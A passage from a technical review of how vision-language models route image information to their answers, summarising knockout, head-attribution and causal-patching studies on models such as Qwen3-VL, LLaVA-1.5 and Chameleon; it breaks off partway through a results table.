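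With step-by-step answers of up to 120 words, by contrast, hiding the image from the entire reply lowered accuracy by 24 or 28 percentage points on one set of 50 pictures, depending on technical settings of the run. When the block began after 32 tokens of the reply, the loss was still about two thirds as large as when it began after one token, and it became small when the block began after 64. On TallyQA, the loss had faded by 32 tokens. Blocking only layers 40 and above throughout the reply lowered accuracy about as much as blocking every layer, so access to the image in the lower layers was not enough. InternVL3-14B showed the same contrast between direct and step-by-step answers on the coloured shapes.

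A missing count in the prompt does not explain why the step-by-step answers failed. The instruction to reason comes after the question, so under the causal mask the question's words have the same states in both formats. When Osaka and colleagues kept the instruction but forced the reply to begin with the answer, the loss disappeared.

A likely explanation is that the model's final count follows the list of objects it writes, and that list is unreliable when written without access to the image. On TallyQA, step-by-step answers with the image hidden were less accurate than direct answers. Writing out the reasoning made the model depend on image access that it did not need for a direct answer.

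If that is right, supplying the list as text should remove the reply's dependence on the image, and it did. When the prompt stated the colour, shape and location of every object, hiding the image from the reply caused no loss in aggregate accuracy at any point. The same list without colours did not prevent the loss, and neither did unrelated text of equal length, so the protection came from the information the question required.

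A two-part conversation gave a similar result. A fixed first reply stated that the only red triangle was in, say, the lower right quarter of the picture. The model then had to count the blue objects in that quarter. If the first reply also stated the colours of the objects there, hiding the image during the second answer caused almost no loss. A reply of the same length that named only their shapes did not help. InternVL3-14B gave the same result with these replies, but its results in the two-part task differed less clearly between conditions when the information came from a description added to the prompt.

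### Before and after the colours are written

Osaka and colleagues then let the model supply the colours itself. They chose where to start blocking based on the content of each reply, rather than after a fixed number of tokens. One block began just before the model wrote the first colour needed, and another began after the reply contained enough information to determine the count.

Blocking attention at the earlier stage caused a loss of 16.7 percentage points, and blocking it at the later stage caused none. When attention from the question to the image was also blocked, the losses were 29.0 and 1.4 points. The result held when the comparison included only images for which the reply reached both stages.

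A loss before the colours appear could still come from disturbing the model, so Osaka and colleagues tested this with a form of causal patching. They replaced the stored keys and values of the image tokens with those from a picture in which some objects had different colours, which changed the correct count. The states of the prompt and the reply so far still came from the original picture.

Making the swap before the model had written the colours shifted its answers towards the count in the new picture, but making it afterwards produced no observed shift. Recolouring an irrelevant object instead lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.3 to 4.6). Replacing the image states with identical ones from the same picture reproduced the reply token for token.

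This is the best evidence that a model takes details from the picture while it generates the answer. The model had already processed the question tokens with the original picture, but its answers moved towards the new one. Disruption explains this result less well than it would explain a drop in accuracy, because disruption alone gives no reason to expect answers closer to the new count.

The evidence comes from one model and synthetic pictures. Osaka and colleagues used the same pictures to develop their rule for recognising a sufficient reply, without an independent annotator. By the later stage, the model has also written more and may have settled on an answer, so they do not claim that writing the colours down causes the change.

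### The same words after different access

Osaka and colleagues tested whether two runs with the same words depend equally on the image from then on, as they should if only the visible text matters. They replayed the first 64 tokens of a reply, with the question either able or unable to read the image, and recomputed the states of those tokens. They then hid the image from the rest of the reply and measured the loss on 100 pictures.

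| Question could read the image in the original run | Question can read the image in the replay | Accuracy before and after the later block | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87% → 81% | 6 |
| Yes | No | 80% → 66% | 14 |
| No | Yes | 83% → 67% | 16 |
| No | No | 69% → 33% | 36 |

The model's score dropped more when the question tokens could not attend to the image, whichever run the 64 tokens came from. The difference was 8 points for the first pair (95% confidence interval 1 to 15) and 20 points for the second (9 to 31). The question tokens, or the replayed words that attend to them, must therefore hold useful information that is not in the visible text. This supports one part of Kaduri and colleagues' view, that the prompt holds image content, but for a specific question rather than a general description.

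The size of the effect is less certain. The three possible answers were equally common, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. In ordinary runs with the question blocked, 43 of 67 errors after a block at token 64 were answers that the quarter contained only the object from the first question. A recurring mistake like this can make the loss large without showing how much information the question tokens normally hold. InternVL3-14B also showed a larger loss with the question blocked, but only when the image was hidden from the start of the answer.

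### How long the model needs the image

Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, found that in longer reasoning, models attend strongly to the image for a short initial period, then less as the reply grows. They also found that reasoning step by step can lower scores on tasks that mainly test perception. It raised Qwen3-VL-2B's score on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, from 35.5% to 55.9%, but lowered its score on RealWorldQA, a test of spatial perception, from 65.1% to 60.7%. They attribute such losses to wrong assumptions and accumulated errors in the written reasoning. This is plausible if, as Osaka and colleagues' results suggest, the answer comes to depend on what the model has written.

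Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested whether eight models from three families still needed the image partway through the reply by removing all image tokens from memory at that point. They could remove up to 59% of the prompt's tokens with a very small loss in performance, and up to 65% on video tasks with no loss. Removing the image tokens from the upper layers for the whole reply allowed a reduction of only 11%.

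When the image becomes unnecessary depends on what the model has already written. Osaka and colleagues removed the image at token 64. Among replies that had already stated the necessary colours, the number of correct answers stayed at 42. Among those that had not yet stated any of them, it fell from 27 to 23, or from 62 to 29 when attention from the question to the image had been blocked. Gupta and colleagues found that attention returned to the image when a model had to answer a second question about a chart in the same reply. A system that discards the image after a fixed number of words could therefore answer the first question correctly but no longer have the image when it answers the second.

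## The view that template and boundary tokens receive the image content

Most of the knockouts described so far did not isolate the template tokens, such as the word "ASSISTANT" before the reply. Kim and colleagues isolated them and found that when a model names the main object in a photograph, the question tokens contribute almost no image content to the answer. The content goes to the template tokens and the last position instead. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) studied another kind of model and traced much of the content to a single boundary token between the image and the text.

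### Ten models and one question

Kim and colleagues tested ten models from four families: LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT with 7 and 13 billion parameters each, InternVL2.5 with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion, and Qwen2-VL with 2 and 7 billion. The prompt was always "What is the main object in the image?", followed by a request for a single word. It gives no options or hints, so the model has to get the answer from the picture. The team used 200 COCO photographs that show one main object and for which the model answered correctly.

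The first experiments blocked one attention head at a time, using mean ablation instead of setting attention scores to minus infinity. Blocking a single head rarely made much difference in LLaVA-1.5 7B. Many heads may each contribute a little, or several may carry the same content, so that the others compensate when one is blocked.

Suppose heads A and B each deliver enough image information for the model to answer "dog". Blocking either head alone doesn't change the answer, but blocking both makes the model fail.

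### Head attribution

To get around this, Kim and colleagues blocked large random sets of heads and worked out each head's contribution from the results. They call the method head attribution. For each photograph it runs as follows:

1. Pick 75% of the heads at random and replace the image keys and values they read with averages from other photographs. LLaVA-1.5 7B has 1,024 heads, so 256 can still read the actual picture.
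2. Run the model and record the logit of the answer, on a scale where 0 is the value with every head blocked and 1 is the value with none blocked.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times with new random sets.
4. Fit a linear regression to 80% of the runs, predicting the score from which heads were open.
5. Check its predictions on the other 20%.

The regression has the form

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n$$

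where $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ can read the picture and 0 if it is blocked, and $b$ is a constant. The coefficient $\theta_n$ estimates how much the score rises when head $n$ is open, and Kim and colleagues take it as the head's contribution.

In the example, B is blocked in three quarters of the runs. Unblocking A raises the score from 0 to 1 in those runs and changes nothing in the rest, so A gets a coefficient of about 0.75. B gets the same. If only 12.5% of heads were blocked, each would get about 0.125. This fits the finding that the method identified important heads more efficiently when more than half were blocked. The coefficients are not shares of the answer, since A's and B's add up to 1.5 and the maximum score is 1.

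The regression predicted the held-out runs well, with an average $R^2$ (the proportion of the variation in scores that it explains) of 0.82 in LLaVA-1.5 7B and at least 0.77 in every model. But it adds up a separate contribution from each head, so it cannot represent how heads compensate for one another. All these runs also had three quarters of the heads blocked, which is far from normal operation.

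Kim and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the coefficients find the heads that matter. To test faithfulness, they started with every head blocked and opened them in order of their coefficients until the score passed 0.8. To test completeness, they started with every head open and blocked them in the same order until the score fell below 0.2. They compared this order with a random one and with rankings by attention to the image and by the effect of blocking each head alone. Head attribution needed the fewest heads in both tests.

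Completeness required many more heads than faithfulness, and the gap tended to grow with model size. A fairly small set of heads is enough to produce most of the answer's score, but other heads can still deliver much of the same content when that set is blocked. This redundancy also explains why knocking out single heads has so little effect.

The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Some mattered for nearly every photograph and others only for certain objects. A head's coefficient was not clearly correlated with how much it attended to the image in any of the ten models, so choosing heads by their attention weights would have missed many important ones.

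Kim and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the output of the top-ranked heads. For a photograph of a boat, one head in layer 17 of LLaVA-1.5 7B decoded to words including "boat", "floating" and "dock". Such heads seem to move content that is already close to words, which agrees with Neo and colleagues' finding that some image tokens decode to an object's name. For a photograph of a dog, however, the second-ranked head decoded mostly to unrelated fragments.

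### Which text positions receive the content

Knowing which heads carry the content does not show which positions they deliver it to. Kim and colleagues therefore kept only the smallest set of heads that passed the faithfulness test and blocked the text positions from reading the image, one at a time. The prompt has about 20 text tokens. For position $i$, they measured the relative drop

$$\Delta_i = 1 - \frac{\pi(\text{position } i \text{ blocked})}{\pi(\text{no position blocked})}$$

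and counted a position as important if the drop was above 0.05. In all ten models, the important positions were mainly the template's role words and the last position. LLaVA-1.5 splits "ASSISTANT:" into the tokens "A", "SS", "IST", "ANT" and ":". Blocking the colon did the most damage, and blocking "A" or "IST" also had a large effect. Blocking any one question token had little effect.

This test has the same weakness as blocking single heads, because two question tokens could hold the same content and cover for each other. In a second test, Kim and colleagues therefore let only the important positions read the image and blocked all the others together. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, "A", "IST" and the colon alone kept 97.7% of the score. The other models kept between 82% and 99%:

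| Model | Fit of the head regression ($R^2$) | Score kept when only the important positions read the image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| InternVL2.5 1B | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| InternVL2.5 2B | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 0.90 | 0.99 |
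| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The last column gives scores relative to a run in which most heads were already blocked, and that run kept only about 0.8 of the full model's score. Relative to the full model, the three positions in LLaVA-1.5 7B retain about 0.78 of its score, and the important positions in InternVL2.5 8B retain about 0.66.

More importantly, this test leaves out the redundant heads that the completeness test revealed, so it would miss any image content they bring to the question tokens. The result shows that the most important heads deliver image content mainly to the template tokens and the last position, but it doesn't rule out that the question tokens receive some too.

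Kim and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the question first moves to "ASSISTANT" and the colon, which then collect the matching content from the image. The design of the prompt supports this, because the template tokens are the same every time and can only carry content specific to the question if they receive information from it. But Kim and colleagues infer this step from where the image content arrives. They did not block the template tokens from attending to the question, or measure which transfer happens first. When the question is about the main object, these positions might also pick up the most prominent thing in the picture with little guidance from the question.

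### How this differs from the other two routes

Kim and colleagues' results point to a route through the template, in which the colon receives the image content from "A" and "IST" rather than from a question token such as "cup", as in the text-mediated route. The results also support the direct route, because blocking the colon itself had the largest effect.

The template route could explain a result that Neo and colleagues left open. When they blocked the last position from attending to an object and its surroundings in every layer, LLaVA-1.5 still answered two thirds of the questions correctly. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the role words, which could still attend to the image. That is plausible, but in Neo and colleagues' prompts the reply began with "It is a", so the colon, "It" and "is" could also have passed on the image content.

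Template tokens also seem to store information in some image generators. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that in the Qwen-Image models, five template tokens received 76% of the attention from image positions to the text.

A knockout study can easily miss image content that passes through the template token "ASSISTANT", depending on how it groups that token. If the study counts the token as part of the question, the content appears to pass through the question tokens. If it groups the token with the last position, the content appears to go directly from the image to the last position. If it leaves the token out of both groups, as Salazar and colleagues do with all template tokens, the token can still attend to the image during every knockout.

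Several results described earlier are ambiguous for this reason. Kaduri and colleagues counted all the text of the prompt together, and Saporita and colleagues combined everything except the last position. In their study of safety judgements, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues blocked "the text after the image" as one group. This left only 24–56% of the gap between a model's verdicts on safe and unsafe pictures, whereas blocking only the last position left nearly all of it. The verdict must therefore depend on image content that reaches some earlier text position, but blocking the whole group cannot show whether that position holds a question token or a template token.

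### How far one question can support a general claim

Kim and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the wording of the request. They rephrased it in nine ways, such as asking for the "primary subject" or "key item", and compared the head coefficients for 40 samples per prompt. The average cosine similarity with the original was between 0.91 and 0.97. The pattern of heads was also similar across 300 photographs, sketches and pieces of clip art from the DomainNet dataset.

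These checks make it unlikely that the heads seem important only because of one sentence or one kind of picture. But Kim and colleagues ran them only on LLaVA-1.5 7B and used the same task each time. They compared which heads mattered but did not retest which text positions received the image content. They say it is uncertain whether the findings extend to tasks such as reasoning and locating objects.

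There is reason to expect other questions to behave differently. "What is the main object in the image?" names nothing in the picture, so none of its words is an obvious place to store the answer. In "What colour is the cup?", the word "cup" can pick out the relevant image tokens. In "wood or metal?", the tokens of the correct option can receive the evidence directly, as Zhang and colleagues found. A model could therefore store image content in the template tokens for the first question and in the question tokens for the other two.

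The question tokens appear to matter more for counting. Osaka and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave its count directly, it needed access to the image at the question tokens but not at the header that opens the reply. Their header includes the template's role words and the last position, which Kim and colleagues found to be important.

For these questions, image content in the question tokens was enough, and the header could not fully replace it. Kim and colleagues found nearly the opposite for naming an object. The comparison is not exact, because the studies used different models and Osaka and colleagues measured accuracy, which can stay the same when a logit falls. Kim and colleagues showed, in ten models, how the main heads deliver the content needed to name a picture's main object. Despite the differences between the studies, the counting result is a good reason not to extend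 the template finding to visual questions in general.

### A single marker that carries the picture

Many models place an end-of-image token between the picture and the text. This token comes before the question, so it can hold a general summary of the picture, but its state cannot depend on what the user asks. The "ASSISTANT" token comes after the question and can collect the particular content the question requires.

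Serra and colleagues studied this token in two kinds of model. Chameleon, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, and Emu3, with 8 billion, are native models, which learned text and images together from scratch and can produce both. These models convert a picture into a sequence of discrete codes for its local appearance. Each released version of Emu3 specialised in either generating or understanding images, so Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the image-generating version to do both. The other models, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, Pixtral 12B, Janus 1.3B and VILA-U 7B, build on an existing language model, as LLaVA-1.5 does.

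One knockout stopped the text tokens from attending to the end-of-image token. The other stopped them from attending to any of the image tokens but still let them attend to the end-of-image token. The tests used 2,000 examples from each of three benchmarks: VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and the captioning sets COCO and Flickr30k. They also used ImageNet photographs of animals, scored by how closely the model's output groups pictures of the same species. Higher is better in every column.

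| Model | What the text cannot read | VQAv2 | COCO | Flickr30k | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon 7B | Nothing blocked | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | Nothing blocked | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
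| LLaVA-OneVision | Nothing blocked | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In Chameleon 7B, hiding the end-of-image token did more damage than hiding all the image tokens. This was clearest on ImageNet, where the score fell to almost zero without the end-of-image token but did not fall at all without the image tokens. Hiding the end-of-image token also reduced Chameleon 34B's COCO score from 0.47 to 0.01. LLaVA-OneVision and the other three models built on existing language models showed the opposite pattern.

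Emu3 fits the account less well. Hiding the end-of-image token reduced performance more for captions and animals, but hiding the image tokens reduced it more for VQAv2. This is likely because a summary formed before the question cannot contain every detail a user might ask about, so some details must still come from the image tokens.

Some of the lowest scores probably reflect disruption as well as lost content. A model without access to the picture should still guess some VQAv2 answers correctly, and Pixtral scored 0.37 and VILA-U 0.39 with their image tokens hidden. LLaVA-OneVision's score of 0.00 therefore suggests that it stopped giving usable answers. Chameleon 7B's 0.25 is also low for guessing. In its layers 2 to 6, the end-of-image token received 40–50% of the attention from the text to the picture, so blocking it considerably changes the attention heads in those layers.

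Serra and colleagues' patching experiment is harder to explain by disruption. They took the state of the end-of-image token from a run on a photograph of one animal and put it into a run on a photograph of another, with the prompt "This animal is a". They used ten pairs of species and 100 photographs of each species. When they patched a suitable layer, the first animal became more probable than the second in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. In LLaVA-OneVision the patch had no measurable effect.

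Attention weights would again have been a poor guide to which token carries the image content. In the middle and later layers of Chameleon 7B, the last image token received 66–86% of the text's attention to the image. Yet its hidden states hardly distinguished one species from another, and hiding it lowered the COCO score only to 0.32, while hiding the end-of-image token lowered it to 0.04.

Serra and colleagues suggest that this dependence on one token could come from training a model to produce images as well as text, training it from scratch, or representing pictures by local appearance instead of meaning. Janus and VILA-U also generate images, but hiding the end-of-image token did not hurt their VQAv2 scores, so training a model to produce images cannot be sufficient. Chameleon and Emu3 share the other two possible causes, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of those two.

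Fine-tuning can also remove the dependence. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the native models on 15,000 examples with the end-of-image token hidden from the text. Hiding the token then lowered COCO and VQAv2 scores only slightly, whereas it still caused a large drop after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The architecture already allowed image information to reach the text by other routes, and a short period of training was enough to make the models use them.

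## Whether a knockout shows the route a model uses or one it can fall back on

Serra and colleagues had to fine-tune Chameleon and Emu3 before those models could work without the end-of-image token. Other models may already have two working routes from the image to the answer, without such training. In that case, blocking one route does no damage, so that route looks unused. Salazar and colleagues argue that this happens in ordinary vision-language models and explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies.

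*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this problem with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. In a variant, Suzy's rock arrives first and is the only one that breaks the bottle. Removing it still doesn't change the outcome, because Billy's rock then breaks the bottle instead.

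### Two routes that are each enough

Suppose "red" can reach the colon in the kitchen prompt either directly or through "cup". The table shows the answer each of six possible models would produce under each knockout.

| How the model normally gets "red" | Direct route blocked | Text-mediated route blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, no substitute | Wrong | Red | Wrong |
| Text-mediated route, no substitute | Red | Wrong | Wrong |
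| Both routes, either one enough | Red | Red | Wrong |
| Direct route, text-mediated route in reserve | Red | Red | Wrong |
| Text-mediated route, direct route in reserve | Red | Red | Wrong |
| Both routes, each needed | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

A model that uses both routes and a model that uses one but can fall back on the other give the same results under every knockout. Blocking both routes at least shows that a substitute exists, but no combination of these knockouts can show which route carried the content before the intervention.

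Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two questions. Removing information from a normal run shows whether it was necessary there, while adding it to a run that lacks it shows whether it is sufficient. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that the second effect was much larger than the first for a single attention head in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and its score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Restoring the head in a run on altered names raised the score by 2.58, while removing it from a normal run lowered the score by only 0.29.

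Salazar and colleagues also ask whether the model reads the information from that place in an ordinary run. The model may not use a route that would be sufficient, and it may have alternatives to the route it does use.

### Self-repair in text models

The first evidence that language models compensate for lost parts came from work on text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then compared the fall in the answer's logit with the amount the layer normally adds to it directly. The logit should fall by at least that amount, since later layers also lose the layer's input, but for most prompts and layers it fell by less. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally reduce the leading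 word's logit, reduced it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same tendency for single heads in several model families on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete, varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes overshot. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalisation step, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output aligns with that of the rest of the network shrinks the hidden state, so the division scales up what remains, even if no other component takes over the head's job.

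Researchers also dispute whether anything switches on at all. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the signal of important neurons in steps instead of deleting it, while four text models judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 responded almost linearly, and 52 of those already opposed the signal in the undisturbed model. Their opposition weakened in proportion to the signal, which an experimenter who only deleted the neuron would record as a rescue. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found similar opposition in ordinary runs, with neighbouring layers partly cancelling each other's contributions in five of seven model families.

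Not every mechanism has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after the parts of four text models that distinguish living from non-living things were removed, a second search with the same method found almost no compact replacement. The search could have missed a more diffuse one. Redundancy varies among vision-language models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines conflicts between what a picture shows and what a model already knows. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when a group of heads was disabled did not change when any single head was disabled alone, compared with 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B.

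For knockouts at the last position, the causal mask limits what self-repair can mean. If the colon cannot attend to the image, the hidden states at "cup" and "ASSISTANT" stay the same as in the normal run, because earlier positions do not depend on later ones. So if the answer survives, its content was already stored somewhere in the prompt, and only the colon's use of it can have changed. The knockout itself makes that change more likely, because the attention removed from the image goes to the text.

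### Patching one picture into another

Salazar and colleagues used causal patching to find out which content a model uses when no route is blocked. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B and repeated the core tests on InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5 7B.

The three tasks are recognition (what an object is), localisation (where it is in the picture) and relations (where it is relative to another object). The synthetic version of each has 400 pictures of coloured shapes on a white background. One shape is at the top, bottom, left or right, and for relations a second shape is in the centre. The natural versions use mostly photographs, with 146 recognition questions from Neo and colleagues, 3,407 localisation questions from two datasets and 1,846 relation questions from five.

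For recognition of shapes, the procedure is:

1. Take two pictures that differ only in the answer, such as a red square and a red circle in the same place. Ask the same question about both, and keep the pair only if the model gets both right.
2. Run the model on the circle and save its hidden states.
3. Run it on the square, but at one layer overwrite the states of one group of positions with the saved ones. The group is the image tokens, the question tokens or the last position.
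4. Let the run finish and see how far the answer has moved towards "circle".

Let $p_{\text{square}}$ and $p_{\text{circle}}$ be the probabilities of the answer "circle" in normal runs on the square and on the circle, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ its probability in the patched run. The restoration score is

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{square}}}{p_{\text{circle}} - p_{\text{square}}}$$

and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 counts as the nearer end. If "circle" has a probability of 0.02 for the square and 0.92 for the circle, a patch that raises it to 0.47 scores 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5.

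All attention edges stay open, and every replacement state is one the model produced for a real input. A shift towards "circle" is also much harder to attribute to general damage than a drop in accuracy is.

In a second version, Salazar and colleagues overwrote the question tokens in every layer at once. The image tokens then hold a square and the question tokens a circle, and the answer shows which of them prevails. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, with a request for a single word and no list of options:

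| Task | Pictures | Pairs | Answer follows question tokens | Answer follows image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| Recognition | Natural | 61 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Relations | Synthetic | 200 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Relations | Natural | 959 | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Localisation | Synthetic | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| Localisation | Natural | 1,770 | 89.9% | 10.1% |

Patching one layer at a time gave matching results. For recognition, replacing the image tokens changed the answer even at high layers, while replacing the question tokens had no effect at any layer. For relations, the answer depended on the image tokens in the lower layers, then on the question tokens, then on the last position. Once the question tokens had the content, changing the image tokens no longer affected the answer.

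Localisation is unusual because the same question gives opposite results for shapes and photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that a photograph contains distractors, so the model first has to find the object that the question names. That is plausible, but the image pairs also differ. In the shape pairs, one object moves to another of four places, whereas in the photograph pairs, the second picture is a mirror image of the first, so everything in the scene moves and the answer is always left or right.

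### What changes the route

The format of the request can also change the route. When the prompt listed the possible answers, replacing the question tokens had a substantial effect on recognition in many layers, whereas without the list it had none. Accuracy was about the same with and without the list, so the shift doesn't come from a harder task. The shift fits what Zhang and colleagues found for questions like "wood or metal?". For relations and localisation, listing the answers changed the size of the effects but not which group of tokens had the largest effect.

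Rewording had much less influence. Salazar and colleagues tried other phrasings of each question, such as "State the position of the dog relative to the cat" in place of "Where is the dog in relation to the cat?". The dominant route stayed the same with every phrasing, although for synthetic relations the share of answers that followed the question tokens ranged from 86.5% to 98%. Starting the model's reply with words like "The dog is located at the" didn't change the route either. This makes it less likely that "It is a" explains why Neo and colleagues' results differed from those of Zhang and colleagues.

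The pattern also held in larger versions of the model. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, every recognition answer followed the image tokens. Between 79.5% and 100% of relation answers followed the question tokens, with the lowest figure for the 8B model on shapes. Localisation switched between shapes and photographs at both sizes. Salazar and colleagues did only the patching at these sizes, so it is unknown whether the larger models have the same fallbacks.

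InternVL3.5-4B behaved like Qwen3-VL-4B, with somewhat weaker effects. Patching showed one difference in LLaVA-1.5 7B, which used the question tokens for localisation even with simple shapes.

### An answer from the question tokens alone

The result for recognition invites the conclusion that the question tokens do not contain the object's identity. Salazar and colleagues tested this with corrupted patching:

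1. Run the model on the real picture and save the states of the question tokens in every layer.
2. Run it again with the same question and a picture of random noise.
3. In every layer of this second run, overwrite the question tokens with the saved states.
4. See whether the model gives the right answer for the picture it can no longer access.

Qwen3-VL-4B chose the right answer for all 400 pictures in each synthetic task. For natural pictures, counting only questions it had answered correctly with the real image, it was right on 81.9% of recognition questions, 94.9% of relation questions and 95.8% of localisation questions. Using a plain black or white picture instead of noise raised its accuracy on natural recognition to 91.7%.

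The question tokens therefore hold the shape, and the model can answer from them. But when the question tokens hold a circle and the image tokens hold a square, the model answers "square". Salazar and colleagues conclude that for recognition the text-mediated route is secondary and decides the answer only when the image provides no competing information.

### The same model under knockout

They then blocked each step in all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B. The last three columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

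| Task | Pictures | Normal accuracy | Without image | Last position cannot read image | Question cannot read image | Last position cannot read question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 100 | 24.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition | Natural | 97.9 | 9.6 | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations | Synthetic | 100 | 25.0 | 0 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Relations | Natural | 85.1 | 26.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
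| Localisation | Synthetic | 100 | 24.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Localisation | Natural | 55.7 | 22.7 | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Closing the direct route barely lowered Qwen3-VL's average accuracy on any type of task, even recognition, where patching indicates that the answer comes from the image tokens. From this table alone, one would conclude that the model never uses the direct route. The averages obscure a larger loss of 9.6 points on one of the five relation datasets. Blocking the route also sometimes improved accuracy, as on one set of localisation questions, where InternVL3.5-4B rose from 27.6% to 41.2%. Salazar and colleagues suggest that direct reading can act as a noisy competing signal.

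The large losses occur where patching finds that text tokens mediate the transfer. On natural relations, the image adds 58.7 points (85.1 minus 26.4), and blocking the question tokens from attending to it removes 34.9 of those points, about 60%.

On the synthetic relations, 98% of answers follow the question tokens, but accuracy is still 89.5% when those tokens cannot attend to the image. Salazar and colleagues present text mediation as the fallback for the direct route, but this result shows that the text-mediated route has a substitute too.

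### The template tokens stayed open

The last column for natural relations indicates what that substitute is. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points when the last position could not read the question in any layer. But answering where the dog is in relation to the cat requires knowing that the question is about a dog and a cat. Only the template tokens between the question and the last position can read the question and still pass something to the last position, so they must hold at least what the user asked, and perhaps the finished answer.

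Salazar and colleagues mention that image content could flow through these tokens, but they neither blocked nor patched them. They leave open whether that route or the direct one makes up for the loss.

The gap also affects Salazar and colleagues' main claim. Suppose that in recognition the template tokens normally read the object from the image and the last position reads it from those tokens, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest. Patching the question tokens would then leave the answer unchanged, because the template tokens would still read the original image. Stopping the last position from reading the image would have no effect either. Salazar and colleagues obtained both results, which this account explains without any rerouting. Their patching shows that the object's identity does not normally come through the question tokens, but not that the last position collects it from the image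 tokens in a single step.

A run with both routes blocked would help, and they did not report one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure how far two sources depend on each other with an interaction term. For accuracy $Y$, with each of two routes open or blocked, it is

$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{both open}} - Y_{\text{direct only}} - Y_{\text{text only}} + Y_{\text{neither}}$$

The interaction is zero if the effects of blocking each route add up, negative if either route can replace the other, and positive if each needs the other. For natural recognition in Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy is 97.9 with neither route blocked, and 95.2 and 99.3 with each blocked alone. If blocking both lowered accuracy to the no-image level of 9.6, the interaction would be −87.0, and the routes would be near-perfect substitutes. If accuracy stayed at 95, the interaction would be −1.6, and some third route would be carrying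 the content.

Osaka and colleagues come closer to this design, though with written-out reasoning. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B questions from GQA that identify an object by its relation to another and ask for its colour. Blocking attention from the reply tokens to the image barely lowered accuracy as long as the question tokens could attend to the image. When the question tokens could not, the same block lowered accuracy from the first word on. The model could thus use access to the image during the reply in place of access during the question, but hardly needed it otherwise.

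Experiments on text models also show why joint tests are useful. In GPT-2 small, eight heads are known backups for three primary heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the damage from removing each one alone. This ranking identified the backups with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.94 when the paper first removed the three primary heads and then ranked the rest by how much their importance had grown.

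### LLaVA-1.5 does not fit the account

LLaVA-1.5 7B matters more here than the other models because Neo and colleagues and Kim and colleagues tested it, and Zhang and colleagues tested both it and the 13B version. Its knockout results look quite different from Qwen's. In the table, it scores well above its no-image level on three datasets.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without image | Last position cannot read image | Question cannot read image | Last position cannot read question |
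|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | 100 | 24.5 | −0.5 | −75.5 | −16.5 |
| Localisation, shapes | 75.8 | 27.5 | −5.5 | −49.5 | −47.2 |
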